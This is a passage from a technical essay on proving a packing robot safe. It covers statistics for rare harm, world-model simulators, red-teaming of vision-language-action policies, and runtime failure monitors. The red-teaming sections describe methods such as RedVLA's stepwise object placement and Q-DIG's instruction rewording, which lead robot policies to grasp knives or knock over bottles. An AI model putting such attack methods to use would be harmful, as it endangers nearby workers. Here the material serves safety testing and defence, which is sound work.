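The first term averages over the extra simulated trials. The second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between reality and simulation over the paired trials. Suppose the robot drops a tool in 4% of 5,000 simulated kits. In another 100 kits, each run both on the bench and in simulation, it drops a tool in 9% on the bench and 5% in simulation. The estimated drop rate is 4% + (9% − 5%) = 8%.

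This works even with a poor simulator because the simulated scores cancel on average:

E[μ̂] = E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y].

In the extreme case where every simulated trial succeeds, the simulated averages cancel completely and leave the average of the real trials. A poor simulator costs precision instead. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n,

while real trials alone give Var(Y)/n. Simulation therefore helps only when the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do.

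In the experiments, a real Franka arm picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The researchers used 60 paired trials at a time and scored partial progress from 0 to 1. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. By the researchers' measure, this saved over 25% of the hardware effort needed to reach the same precision with real trials alone. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. With an easier set of starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit.

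The guarantee also assumes that the paired and simulated trials come from the same distribution of situations. The researchers took the extra simulated objects from a separate library and kept only those that resembled the real ones, so their experiments meet this assumption only approximately.

A 20–25% saving is useful, but it doesn't change the problem of rare harm, because the rectifier still depends on the number of real trials. If the real robot does something harmful once in 1,000 kits and the simulated robot never does it, 600 paired trials have a 55% chance of missing it, however many more kits are simulated.

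### World models as simulators

Building a conventional simulator for blades, batteries and hands takes a lot of work. A world model avoids much of that work by learning to predict the camera images. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Google DeepMind's Veo 2 video model on robot recordings. The policy receives generated images for four camera views and chooses the robot's movements, and the model then generates the images that follow.

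The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the model ranked the versions accurately. The team then edited the images to change the background, add a small or large toy, or introduce an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built the same scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. For each condition, this measure finds the largest real difference in success rate that the predictions put in the wrong order, then averages these differences, so zero would be perfect. The agreement is good, but a correlation over four kinds of change is not strong evidence.

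The model's predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It had trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each episode lasted eight seconds, whereas the kit-packing robot takes two minutes per kit. People also had to score the videos.

More recent models match hardware results even better on some measures. The one in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.983 across six policies with 90 sessions each. It replayed actions that the policies had already chosen, which is easier than letting a policy react to generated images. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right, because the correlation would be perfect even if every predicted rate were half the real one.

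World models often err in the dangerous direction, by predicting success when the robot would fail. In *DreamTrue* (2026), standard models showed the robot completing tasks after it had missed its grasp. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested action sequences that had failed on a real arm. A model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations predicted an outcome closer to success for 90% of them. Adding deliberately altered demonstrations, with outcomes checked on the robot, reduced this to 33%. The repair company would have the same problem if it had thrown away the failures and trained a world model on its 5,000 demonstrations.

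World models also handle small changes in the scene poorly. *WorldFailBench* tested seven of them on 60 pairs of similar conditions between which a policy's success rate changed sharply in a conventional simulator. The models understated the change in 95.2% of comparisons. In one task, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

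Errors of several percentage points are far too large for a target of one injury in 6 million kits. The company could still use a world model to find situations worth trying on the real robot, or to replace the simulator in prediction-powered inference. Badithela and colleagues suggest measuring how well paired results agree before relying on such models, and the company would have to do this at its own bench.

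### When service differs from the trials

The main objection to all these bounds is that they assume the trials come from the same conditions as the robot's later work.

Suppose a fraction δ of the kits in service involve conditions that the trials never included. Nothing in the trials limits what happens in those kits, so the best available bound is

p(service) ≤ (1 − δ) p(trials) + δ.

If somebody swaps two bins in 1% of kits and the trials always had the bins in place, the bound after 600 harmless trials rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, or 900 events a year. No number of such trials would bring the bound below 1%. To support the injury target with this bound, the company would have to show that fewer than one kit in 6 million involves an untested condition, which nobody can show about a workplace.

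Stratified sampling deals with the differences that somebody has thought of. The testers divide the work into groups, test each one separately and weight the results by how common each group is in service. For example, a worker's hand might enter the packing area in 5% of kits. A random sample of 600 would include only about 30 such kits. If the testers instead use a dummy hand in all 600 and see no contact with a blade, they can bound the chance at 0.5% for kits with a hand present. Since a blade can't cut a hand that isn't there, the overall bound is

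0.05 × 0.5% = 0.025% per kit,

or 15 events a year instead of 300. If a later count shows that hands enter in 10% of kits, the author can double the figure without repeating the trials. But the testers have to vary when and where the hand appears as much as real workers do, and a group that nobody listed still gets no trials.

The assessor can also use Bayesian statistics to combine the trial results with earlier evidence. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible rate seems before the trials, and update it with the results. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for a new robot. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below some value. The method uses the prior that gives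 the least favourable answer among those that fit that belief.

Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the higher rate that the safety case can tolerate. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above b. After n harmless trials, the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

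Suppose the claim is that the policy misplaces a blade in at most one kit in 3,000, and the assessor is 80% confident beforehand that the rate is below one in 30,000. Confidence in the claim is only 83% after 600 clean kits and reaches 95% after about 5,200, compared with 9,000 under the rule of three. The rule of three measures how surprising the clean run would be if the rate were higher, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the rate is low enough, given the prior. The Bayesian calculation needs fewer trials only because of the initial 80% confidence, which the author has to defend with evidence such as trials of a similar robot.

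Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to trials that may not be independent. They let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed, and the assessor states how confident they are that such a dependence exists. This better accounts for possible correlation between repeated sessions at the same bench, but it can't show how the robot will behave in conditions that nobody tested.

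A developer can't be certain that testing before release covers the conditions a robot will meet in use. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that a developer could release a system that is expected to be acceptably safe, despite a real possibility that it is less safe than expected, if feedback after release can be relied on to reduce the uncertainty quickly. Salako and Muhammad describe a related method, "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. The developer limits the risk at first and expands use as the evidence grows.

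At the bench, the company might run the robot at half speed with sheathed blades for the first 2,000 kits and have someone inspect every kit. If nothing harmful happened, it could raise the speed and later allow bare blades. Each change alters the conditions, so earlier kits count only partly as evidence for the next stage. Even a full year of 60,000 kits without a harmful event would only put an upper bound on the rate of one event per 20,000 kits, or three a year. A fleet of 100 robots could collect the full 300 robot-years in three years, provided they all ran the same software in similar conditions.

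Workers bear the risk while the company collects this evidence, so staged release is defensible only if the stop circuit, the limit on gripping force and the inspections already work on the first day. With these in place, unexpected behaviour from the policy is likely to spoil a kit rather than injure a worker.

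## Searching for dangerous behaviour before deployment

Random trials mostly repeat ordinary work. Suppose that in one kit in 50,000, a bare blade lies across the spanner the robot is about to pick up. The robot will encounter this about once a year, but a random sample of 600 kits has only about a 1% chance of including it. Red-teamers look for such scenes on purpose, so in an afternoon they can test scenes that might take months to come up in random trials.

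### Planning the search

Testers use the hazard log to decide which kinds of harm to look for. The plan sets out what they may change in a scene and by how much. A scene is fair if it could arise within the operating domain or through foreseeable misuse. For example, testers may leave a knife in a bin but may not glue one to a battery.

| What to vary | How far | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Items in the four kits, damaged items, and things that workers might leave behind | A craft knife lying on a screwdriver |
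| Layout | Any bin order, and anywhere a bin can slide | The blade bin pushed towards the workers |
| Light and cameras | The permitted range of lighting, plus smudged lenses and nudged cameras | Low sun reflecting off the tray |
| Wording | Anything the reasoning model might send to the VLA | "Cutter" instead of "knife" |
| People | A dummy hand anywhere that a worker can reach | A hand going for the same tool as the gripper |

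Hostile instructions and specially altered objects can also misdirect robots.

A finding is a harmful event, as the company defined it for its trials, not just a failure to pack. The testers also need a graded score, because most scenes will be harmless and a pass alone doesn't show where to look next. If moving the dummy hand 5 centimetres to the left shrinks its gap to the blade from 18 centimetres to 11, it makes sense to try further left.

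The plan should set a number of trials for each hazard, or the testers will spend most of their time on whichever one is easiest to trigger. Published searches use between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of simulated trials. At two minutes a kit, 3,000 trials on the real robot would take 100 hours and 30,000 would take 1,000 hours, so the company would have to search mostly in simulation and keep the robot for confirming the findings.

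### Searches for conditions that make the robot fail

The cheapest method needs no trials in the changed conditions at all. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, developed RoboART, which starts with camera images of ordinary scenes and uses an image-editing model to alter them, for example by adding a person near the table. It then measures how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image is from its representations of ordinary ones. An image counts as anomalous if the distance exceeds a threshold, and the predicted success rate is

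1 − (share of edited images that are anomalous).

If 40 out of 100 edited images of the bench were anomalous, RoboART would predict a success rate of 60%.

The researchers ran over 500 hardware trials to check RoboART's predictions for two policies in twelve changed conditions. Predicted and real success rates differed by less than 0.19 (19 percentage points) on average. For one of the policies, the project page for *Predictive Red Teaming* reports an average error of 0.1 and a rank correlation of 0.8. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would greatly reduce success and that adding objects would have little effect. When the researchers collected more training data in the three conditions with the lowest predicted success, success there rose two- to sevenfold.

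An error of 10 or 19 points is acceptable for deciding what to test first. The more serious problem for a safety case is that RoboART predicts task success rather than safety. Suppose the edit adds a hand to the tray and the policy's representation barely changes. RoboART would predict that the robot will pack the kit as usual, and it might be right. But the testers are looking for a policy that barely responds to a hand, so they should treat a good score on that image as a reason to try the scene with a dummy.

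Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, used simulation to map where a robot stops being reliable. The first 20,000 trials, split between two robot arms, covered conditions such as weight and the number of obstacles evenly. Another 10,000 concentrated on conditions where one arm had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, because conditions in which a robot always succeeds or always fails reveal little about where the boundary lies. The whole search took less than 14 hours on one graphics processor. For a Franka arm, the boundary at which it succeeded half the time was

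μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m),

where μ is the coefficient of friction and m is the object's mass in kilograms. By this formula, an object of 100 grams needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43, and one of a kilogram needs about 0.82.

The company could use a curve like this to find how oily a spanner can get before the robot starts dropping it. But a robot that drops half its spanners would be unacceptable, so the company needs the boundary for a drop rate of perhaps 1 in 1,000, and sampling around a 50% drop rate provides little data there. The extra trials also improved the predictions only slightly. The chance that the model gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success rose from 75.4% to 78.0%.

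The arms in that search ran a scripted program. When Kim tried seven VLAs in the same simulator, they failed in all 68 scenes, including 20 ordinary ones. One of them had succeeded 97.65% of the time in the simulator that matched its training. Before starting a search, testers therefore have to check that the policy can do its normal job in their simulator, because otherwise every scene will seem to reveal a new dangerous behaviour.

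An optimiser can search for failures more directly by repeatedly changing a scene a little and keeping the changes that make the robot do worse. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the shapes of objects. The method moves a few points on an object's surface, holds others fixed so that the object stays recognisable, and tests the result in simulation. On a real arm, one policy plugged in an ordinary USB connector in 90% of trials. With 3D-printed versions of two shapes the method had found, its success rates were 22.5% and 55% (40 trials each), compared with the simulator's predictions of 25% and 45%. In another test, the success rate for grasping a screwdriver fell from 90% to 35% when the researchers replaced it with an altered one.

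None of these policies was a VLA, and a badly inserted plug seldom hurts anyone. The screwdriver result still matters for the packing bench because suppliers change handle shapes without notice. The company could buy a few brands of each tool and include them in the search, which would be more realistic than printing unusual ones.

### Keeping the search varied

An optimiser that searches only for the worst result tends to keep finding the same failure. Quality-diversity methods avoid this by dividing the possibilities into categories and keeping the worst result found in each.

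*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the wording of instructions. It built on Embodied Red Teaming, in which a vision-language model takes the starting scene and examples of instructions that made the robot fail, and writes more instructions. The method then picks the most varied batch and tests it on the robot in simulation. Srikanth and colleagues found that some of the instructions Embodied Red Teaming produced were unlike anything a user would say. Their own method, Q-DIG, asks for rewordings in eight set styles, such as slang, rare words and needless adverbs. A robot that can push a Coke can when told to in plain words may miss it when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

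If the robot succeeds with probability p under a given wording, Q-DIG scores that wording as

J = p(1 − p).

The score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always fails. This steers the search away from gibberish, which would always fail. In simulation, Q-DIG found more varied failures than Embodied Red Teaming, and people judged its instructions more natural. Fine-tuning the policy on these instructions improved its success with wordings it had not seen. Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, also search for varied wordings, and describe sensitivity to language as a neglected safety concern.

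For a safety case, the search should score each wording by its chance of causing harm, so a wording that causes harm every time gets the highest score. Workers use the bench's four buttons, so their own phrasing doesn't reach the robot, but the reasoning model still writes instructions for the VLA. The company should log a few thousand of these instructions, look at how their wording varies, and start the search from those variations.

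*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to scenes. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that describe the positions of the objects, the camera, the light and the colours. It sorts scenes by the policy's internal state at the start of the task, and a new failure scores higher if its scene produces a different internal state. In 3,200 simulated trials, four per scene, Q-DEG found hundreds of scenes in which π0.5 sometimes failed. These scenes were more varied than those an ordinary optimiser found.

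Q-DEG gives no credit for a scene in which all four trials fail, partly because the task may be impossible and partly because the researchers wanted successful trials to train on. This rule would be a mistake at the bench, because when a worker's hand covers the whole tray, the robot can't pack it but can still respond safely by waiting. The testers should exclude only scenes in which no safe response exists.

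### RedVLA and the search for harm

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, searched for harm rather than failed tasks. They state the problem as

maximise E[C(τ)] subject to E[R(τ)] ≥ δ,

where τ is what happens in a trial, C measures how badly the robot breaks a chosen safety rule, R measures its progress on the task, and δ is the least progress that counts as success. The tester looks for the starting scene that makes C as large as possible while the task remains feasible. In principle the tester could also change the instruction, but RedVLA keeps it fixed and adds or moves a single object, such as a knife or a wine bottle.

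The method first runs the policy in the ordinary scene and records the gripper's path. It marks the regions where the gripper travels, closes, or repeatedly moves up and down. Policies tend to ignore objects outside these regions, so a person places the object inside one of them and checks that the robot could still do the task safely. This takes three to five minutes per scene.

Software then adjusts the position. If the aim is a collision, it finds the point x* on the gripper's latest path that came closest to the object's position p. If the aim is for the robot to grasp the object, x* is the nearest place where the gripper closed. The object then moves a small distance α towards that point:

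p ← p + α (x* − p) / ‖x* − p‖.

If α is 1 centimetre and the gripper missed a bottle by 6 centimetres, the bottle starts the next trial about 5 centimetres from the old path. The software stops when the robot breaks the rule or after ten rounds. The method doesn't need access to the policy's weights, so a company could use it on a licensed model.

The researchers built 135 scenes in the LIBERO simulator and tested six models. The last column shows the results of running each model once more on the scenes that had worked on it.

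| Model | Success in ordinary scenes | Broke the safety rule in the search | Broke it again in a single rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 64.9% | 45.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 90.5% | 70.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.3% | 89.9% | 64.3% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 98.5% | 91.6% | 69.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 59.3% |

The robots picked up knives, knocked over bottles and put books on lit stoves, mostly while doing their assigned tasks. π0.5 completed the task but also broke the rule in 64% of all trials. It broke the rule without touching anything relevant to the task in only 2%.

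The last two columns probably differ because the search gives the robot up to ten chances to do harm. The policies also vary from one trial to the next, so a scene that produced harm once may not do so again. The rerun figures, which are still high, are therefore a better guide to how dangerous the scenes are.

The more capable version was easier to lead into harm in each of the three model families, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In two of the families, the difference was about 2 percentage points, well within the variation between repeated runs. The large difference, between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, came mostly from scenes where causing harm takes several steps, such as turning on a stove and then putting something flammable on it. OpenVLA often couldn't complete those steps. In scenes where a single wrong movement was enough, OpenVLA broke the rules over 90% of the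 time, as the other models did.

Despite this objection, a company that upgrades its VLA shouldn't expect the new model to pass a search for dangerous behaviour just because the old one did. Clumsiness sometimes prevents harm, as it did in *HazardArena*, and a better model removes that protection without necessarily being more cautious.

The researchers also tested π0 and π0.5 on a real Franka arm with three simple tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, which the arm normally completed over 90% of the time. When they laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's way, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. These figures are rough because each task had only ten trials, and 9 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate of 55%, but they show that the problem also occurs on a real robot.

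### Why these are not accident rates

A rate of 95.5% doesn't mean that π0.5 is dangerous 95.5% of the time. For one of the models, Zhang and colleagues give a rate of 93.2% with the added object and 0.5% in the original scenes, partly because a robot can't pick up a knife that isn't there. To get an accident rate, the author has to multiply by how often the scene occurs:

P(harm) = Σ P(scene) × P(harm | scene).

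Suppose the search finds that when a bare blade lies across the spanner, the robot picks up the blade in 95% of trials. If a blade lies there in one kit in 50,000, the robot will pick it up about 1.1 times a year. If a blade lies there in one kit in 500, the robot will pick it up 114 times a year. The search provides only the 95%, so the company has to watch the bench to learn how often a blade lies across the spanner.

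The sum also includes scenes that nobody has thought of, so adding up the findings gives only a lower bound on the harm. The calculation is still useful for deciding what to fix first. A scene that is rare today may become common when a supplier changes its packaging.

### From simulation to guarded hardware

The testers should repeat every dangerous scene from the simulator on the real robot, behind a fence with nobody inside. They can use blunted blades of the same weight and appearance, battery cases with no cells in them, and a dummy hand with force sensors. The first few runs should be slow, to check that the equipment is set up correctly. The rest have to be at full speed, because slowing the arm changes what the cameras show between one chunk of actions and the next, and the policy may behave differently.

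Some scenes that are dangerous in simulation will prove harmless on the real robot. The testers should keep these scenes, since the next version of the policy may react differently, and try to find out what the simulator got wrong. Goel and colleagues found that simulation closely matched reality for plugs, but plugs are rigid, and a simulator will probably do worse with torn packaging or a human hand.

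Testing scenes that were safe in simulation is just as important. If testers run 30 of these scenes, chosen at random, on the robot and one ends in harm, the simulator misses real dangers. If none does, the rate of harm in such scenes could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. People who have worked with the robot should also get time to try whatever they like, because they will have noticed odd behaviour that no simulator reproduces.

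### What happens to a finding

Suppose the testers lay a craft knife on top of a screwdriver in its bin, and the robot picks up the knife in 9 of 20 trials. This result is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the robot leaves unlisted objects alone, and the author records it under that claim in the safety case. The entry should include the exact scene, the software version, the number of trials and an estimate of how often the scene occurs at the bench.

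The company next decides how to fix the problem. Changing the bench is often better than retraining the robot. If workers had a holder for their craft knives and the bins had lids, knives would seldom end up on the screwdrivers. The testers then have to check the new arrangement too, perhaps by asking workers to use it for a week and counting the knives left in bins.

If the company does retrain, a single clean rerun is almost no evidence that it worked. The old policy left the knife alone in 55% of trials. Five clean reruns in a row would happen by luck

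0.55⁵ ≈ 5%

of the time, so five or six is a sensible minimum for this scene. For a scene that caused harm in only one trial out of 20, the same standard requires 59. The testers therefore need to measure how often each finding recurs before anyone tries to fix it.

A policy that passes the original scene may have learned only that scene, so it also needs to be tested on others. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on its own successful trials from Q-DEG's search and held back a fifth of the scenes for testing. The table gives its success rates before and after fine-tuning.

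| Test scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from Q-DEG's own search | 38.0% | 81.8% |
| From an ordinary optimiser's search | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| From random changes | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| Standard tasks | 98.4% | 95.6% |

The policy hardly improved on scenes from a different search, so a company that looked only at the first row would wrongly think it had solved most of the problem. Goel and colleagues restored the success rate on their two altered plugs to 90% and 82.5% by retraining. However, they tested each retrained policy only on the plug it had trained with and on the original, so the results don't show whether either policy could handle a third shape.

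The retest should therefore use variants that the engineers did not use in the retraining, and some should come from a different method or person. For the craft knife, the testers might try other knives, other bins and a knife lying under the screwdriver. If the policy fails and the engineers retrain it on those variants, they need a new set for the next retest.

Retraining slightly reduced π0.5's success on standard tasks, as the last row of the table shows, and another model, π0-FAST, fell from 96.8% to 89.6%. A policy that has learned to avoid knives on screwdrivers might have become worse at placing blades, so the company has to repeat its ordinary safety trials as well as the search.

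### What a search that finds nothing is worth

The rule of three doesn't apply to a search that finds nothing dangerous, because the scenes aren't a random sample of the robot's work. The value of such a search depends on whether it would have found a dangerous flaw if there had been one. To measure this, the company's engineers could train ten deliberately flawed versions of the policy, for example by removing every demonstration that shows a hand, and give them to testers who don't know what is wrong.

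Suppose the testers find the flaw in eight of the ten, and an assessor thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a flaw like these in the real policy. After a clean search, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

If the testers had found only three of the ten, the probability would be 41%, so the clean search would have changed little. The calculation covers only flaws that resemble the planted ones, and ten is a small sample for estimating a detection rate. Even so, the calculation is much better than assuming that a long search was thorough.

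A second check is to have two teams search separately and use the overlap to estimate how many dangerous scenes neither has found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team finds 12 dangerous scenes, the other finds 10, and 6 scenes appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the obvious scenes and miss the same obscure ones.

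A search can also find nothing when the robot is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues note that unsafe behaviour is harder to trigger in a policy that can barely do its task, so finding none in a clumsy robot is weak evidence of safety. Srikanth and colleagues excluded some tasks from their wording search because the policies solved them from the images alone. Rewording the instructions for such a policy would reveal nothing, even though a robot that ignores its instructions is itself a hazard. RedVLA checks only for breaches of rules that people wrote in advance. If nobody at the repair company writes a rule about battery terminals touching metal, the robot could short-circuit a battery in every trial and the search would still report no findings.

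## Detecting failures while the robot works

The robot will eventually meet a dangerous scene that neither the trials nor the search included. A runtime monitor checks the policy as it runs and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. The alarm might stop the arm, send a finished kit for inspection or call a person. Before the safety case can rely on a monitor, the company has to know how many failures it catches, whether it catches them in time, and how often it interrupts the robot when nothing is wrong.

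### What monitors read

One family of monitors reads the policy's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to choosing an action. The researchers behind *SAFE* (2025) found that activations from failing runs tend to cluster together, even when the tasks differ. Their monitor uses a small network g to score the activations e at each moment, and adds up the scores so far:

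sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)),

where σ squeezes each score to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total up for failed runs and down for successful ones. People only have to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking the moment it went wrong.

FAIL-Detect, an earlier project, compared monitors that need no examples of failed runs. One of the best, LogpZO, learns from successful runs and gives a high score to anything unlike them. Other monitors measure how much the policy's proposed actions disagree, either by sampling several actions from the same image or, like STAC, by comparing the overlapping parts of successive action chunks. FIPER raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions also vary widely, so a new bench colour alone should not trigger it.

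*SAFE* compared several monitors in simulation. The table gives the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Monitor | What it reads | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (simpler version) | Activations, compared with past successes and failures | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| LogpZO | Activations, scored by how unusual they are | 79.7% | 71.0% |
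| Action variance | Differences among ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| STAC | Consistency between successive chunks | 63.5% | 65.1% |

The comparison is a little unfair to STAC, which originally used 256 sampled actions rather than the ten used here. But generating even ten actions made π0 about 1.5 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond. SAFE's lead over LogpZO is small on familiar tasks, and the packing robot does the same four jobs all year.

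A separate model can use camera images to estimate whether a step has succeeded or how much of the task is complete. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google DeepMind's reasoning model correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from 57.4% of the time. That accuracy might be enough to detect an arm that has been stuck for a minute, but not an arm that moves smoothly while packing the wrong knife.

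*SAFE*'s labels record only whether the robot completed its task. If the robot knocked a blade off the bench and then finished the kit, training would lower the monitor's failure score for that run. The company should therefore label its runs for harm as well as for completion.

### Setting the threshold

A monitor produces a score and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using runs that went well, based on the false alarm rate the company will accept, for example at most α = 10% of good kits.

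1. The engineers record the scores while the robot packs one set of good kits, and calculate the average score μₜ at each moment t.
2. They record another n = 99 good kits. For each kit, they find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeded the average, r = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ).
3. They sort these 99 values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, counting from the smallest. Call it q.
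4. In service, the alarm sounds whenever sₜ > μₜ + q.

If the next good kit comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its r is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100. It triggers the alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%, however good or bad the monitor is.

The 10% is an average over all the sets of 99 kits that the engineers might have recorded. With the set they did record, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. With n kits, the smallest false-alarm limit they can set is 1/(n + 1). To allow only one false alarm in an eight-hour shift of 240 kits, they would need at least 239 good kits for the second step.

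The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that gave every kit the same score would satisfy it by never sounding the alarm, but would miss every failure. The author therefore needs separate evidence of how many failures the monitor catches, from runs in which the policy failed.

### Why the guarantee lapses

The ranking argument holds only if the next kit comes from the same conditions as the calibration kits. If a cleaner nudges a camera, scores may rise on every kit, and the false-alarm rate could go far above 10% even though the formula and threshold haven't changed.

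Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a SAFE monitor for such changes. They added distracting objects and clutter, reworded the instructions, and ran the policy again. They used these runs to train and calibrate the monitor. They measured the results with the F1 score, averaged over nine thresholds. The F1 score is high only if the monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct.

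| Policy on a real Franka arm | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The extra runs helped, but with π0 a monitor that sounded the alarm every time would still have scored higher. This is partly because more than half of the test runs failed, which raises the score for constant alarms. At a bench where failures are rare, constant alarms would score close to zero, so the author can't carry these figures over to the safety case.

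Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee, and that detection may still get worse under changes that the added runs did not cover. The company should calibrate the monitor with the bins, lighting and worn grippers of ordinary shifts, and then count false alarms in service. If false alarms rise well above the limit, something has changed, and the monitor's detection rate is also in doubt.

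### A monitor trained on unsafe behaviour

SimpleVLA-Guard comes closer to what a safety case needs, because Zhang and colleagues trained it to detect harm. It reads π0's activations over time. The researchers trained it on unsafe runs from the RedVLA search, safe runs with the same kinds of hazard present, and ordinary safe runs. Without the safe runs that contain hazards, the monitor might only learn to recognise a hazard, such as a knife on the table.

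On recorded runs, with false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor detected 73.4% of unsafe runs on familiar tasks and 69.1% on two tasks it had not trained on. The researchers then let it halt the robot in simulation, with a stricter conformal limit of 5%.

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs without the monitor | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Harmful runs with the monitor | 31.4% | 46.7% |
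| Loss of success in ordinary scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The second set of results is better evidence, because an alarm counted only if it stopped the robot in time. Harm fell to about a third of its original rate on familiar tasks and to about half on new ones. The 10-point loss on new tasks is twice the 5% limit. One might expect this when the monitor is used outside the conditions it was calibrated for, but two tasks are too few to be sure.

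At the packing bench, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean three needless stops an hour, or 6,000 a year. If the policy did something dangerous with one kit in 1,000, there would be about 136 false alarms for every real one, and workers would soon learn to restart the robot without looking.

The benefit is also modest. A monitor that catches 73.4% of dangerous events misses 26.6%, so it reduces the number that get through by a factor of

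1 / 0.266 ≈ 3.8.

The policy would then be allowed to breach the 20-centimetre limit once in 80,000 kits instead of once in 300,000. Showing that it meets this requirement would still take about 240,000 trials without a breach, or four years of the robot's work. The calculation also assumes that the monitor would work as well on ordinary accidents as on the scenes that Zhang and colleagues built to cause harm.

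The same monitor would be much more useful if the company let the robot finish after an alarm, then sent the flagged kit for a second, more careful check. Three extra inspections an hour, at a minute each, would take little time. The second check only helps with hazards that the robot leaves in the kit.

### Reasoning models as supervisors

A reasoning model could watch the bench and recognise hazards that nobody trained a monitor to detect. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested this ability with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. They used generative models to turn injury reports from American hospitals into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. A third part of the benchmark has 164 images, each with a stated limit, such as the heaviest object a robot can lift.

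The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios, on average. They did worse when they had to judge actions or watch videos. The best model correctly judged whether an action was safe 74% of the time. When asked to point at objects or places that respected a robot's limits, the models chose ones that broke them in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when somebody could have prevented the injury was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, during which a reaching hand travels 1.5 metres.

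Newer models are considerably better at detecting people nearby. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 93.0% on a test of detecting people within a metre, compared with 51.1% for its predecessor a few months earlier. Hansen and Xu describe the model stopping a humanoid when a person came near and restarting it once the area was clear.

This is impressive, but a protective stop needs far higher reliability. If workers reached into the packing area 50 times a day and all of the model's errors were missed people, it would miss three or four reaches every day. Speed is another obstacle. According to Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming*, the streaming version accepts at most one video frame a second, and a new frame triggers reasoning about the scene only if a text or audio prompt comes with it. Google suggests sending a prompt every second, but a hand could reach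 the blade and withdraw between two frames.

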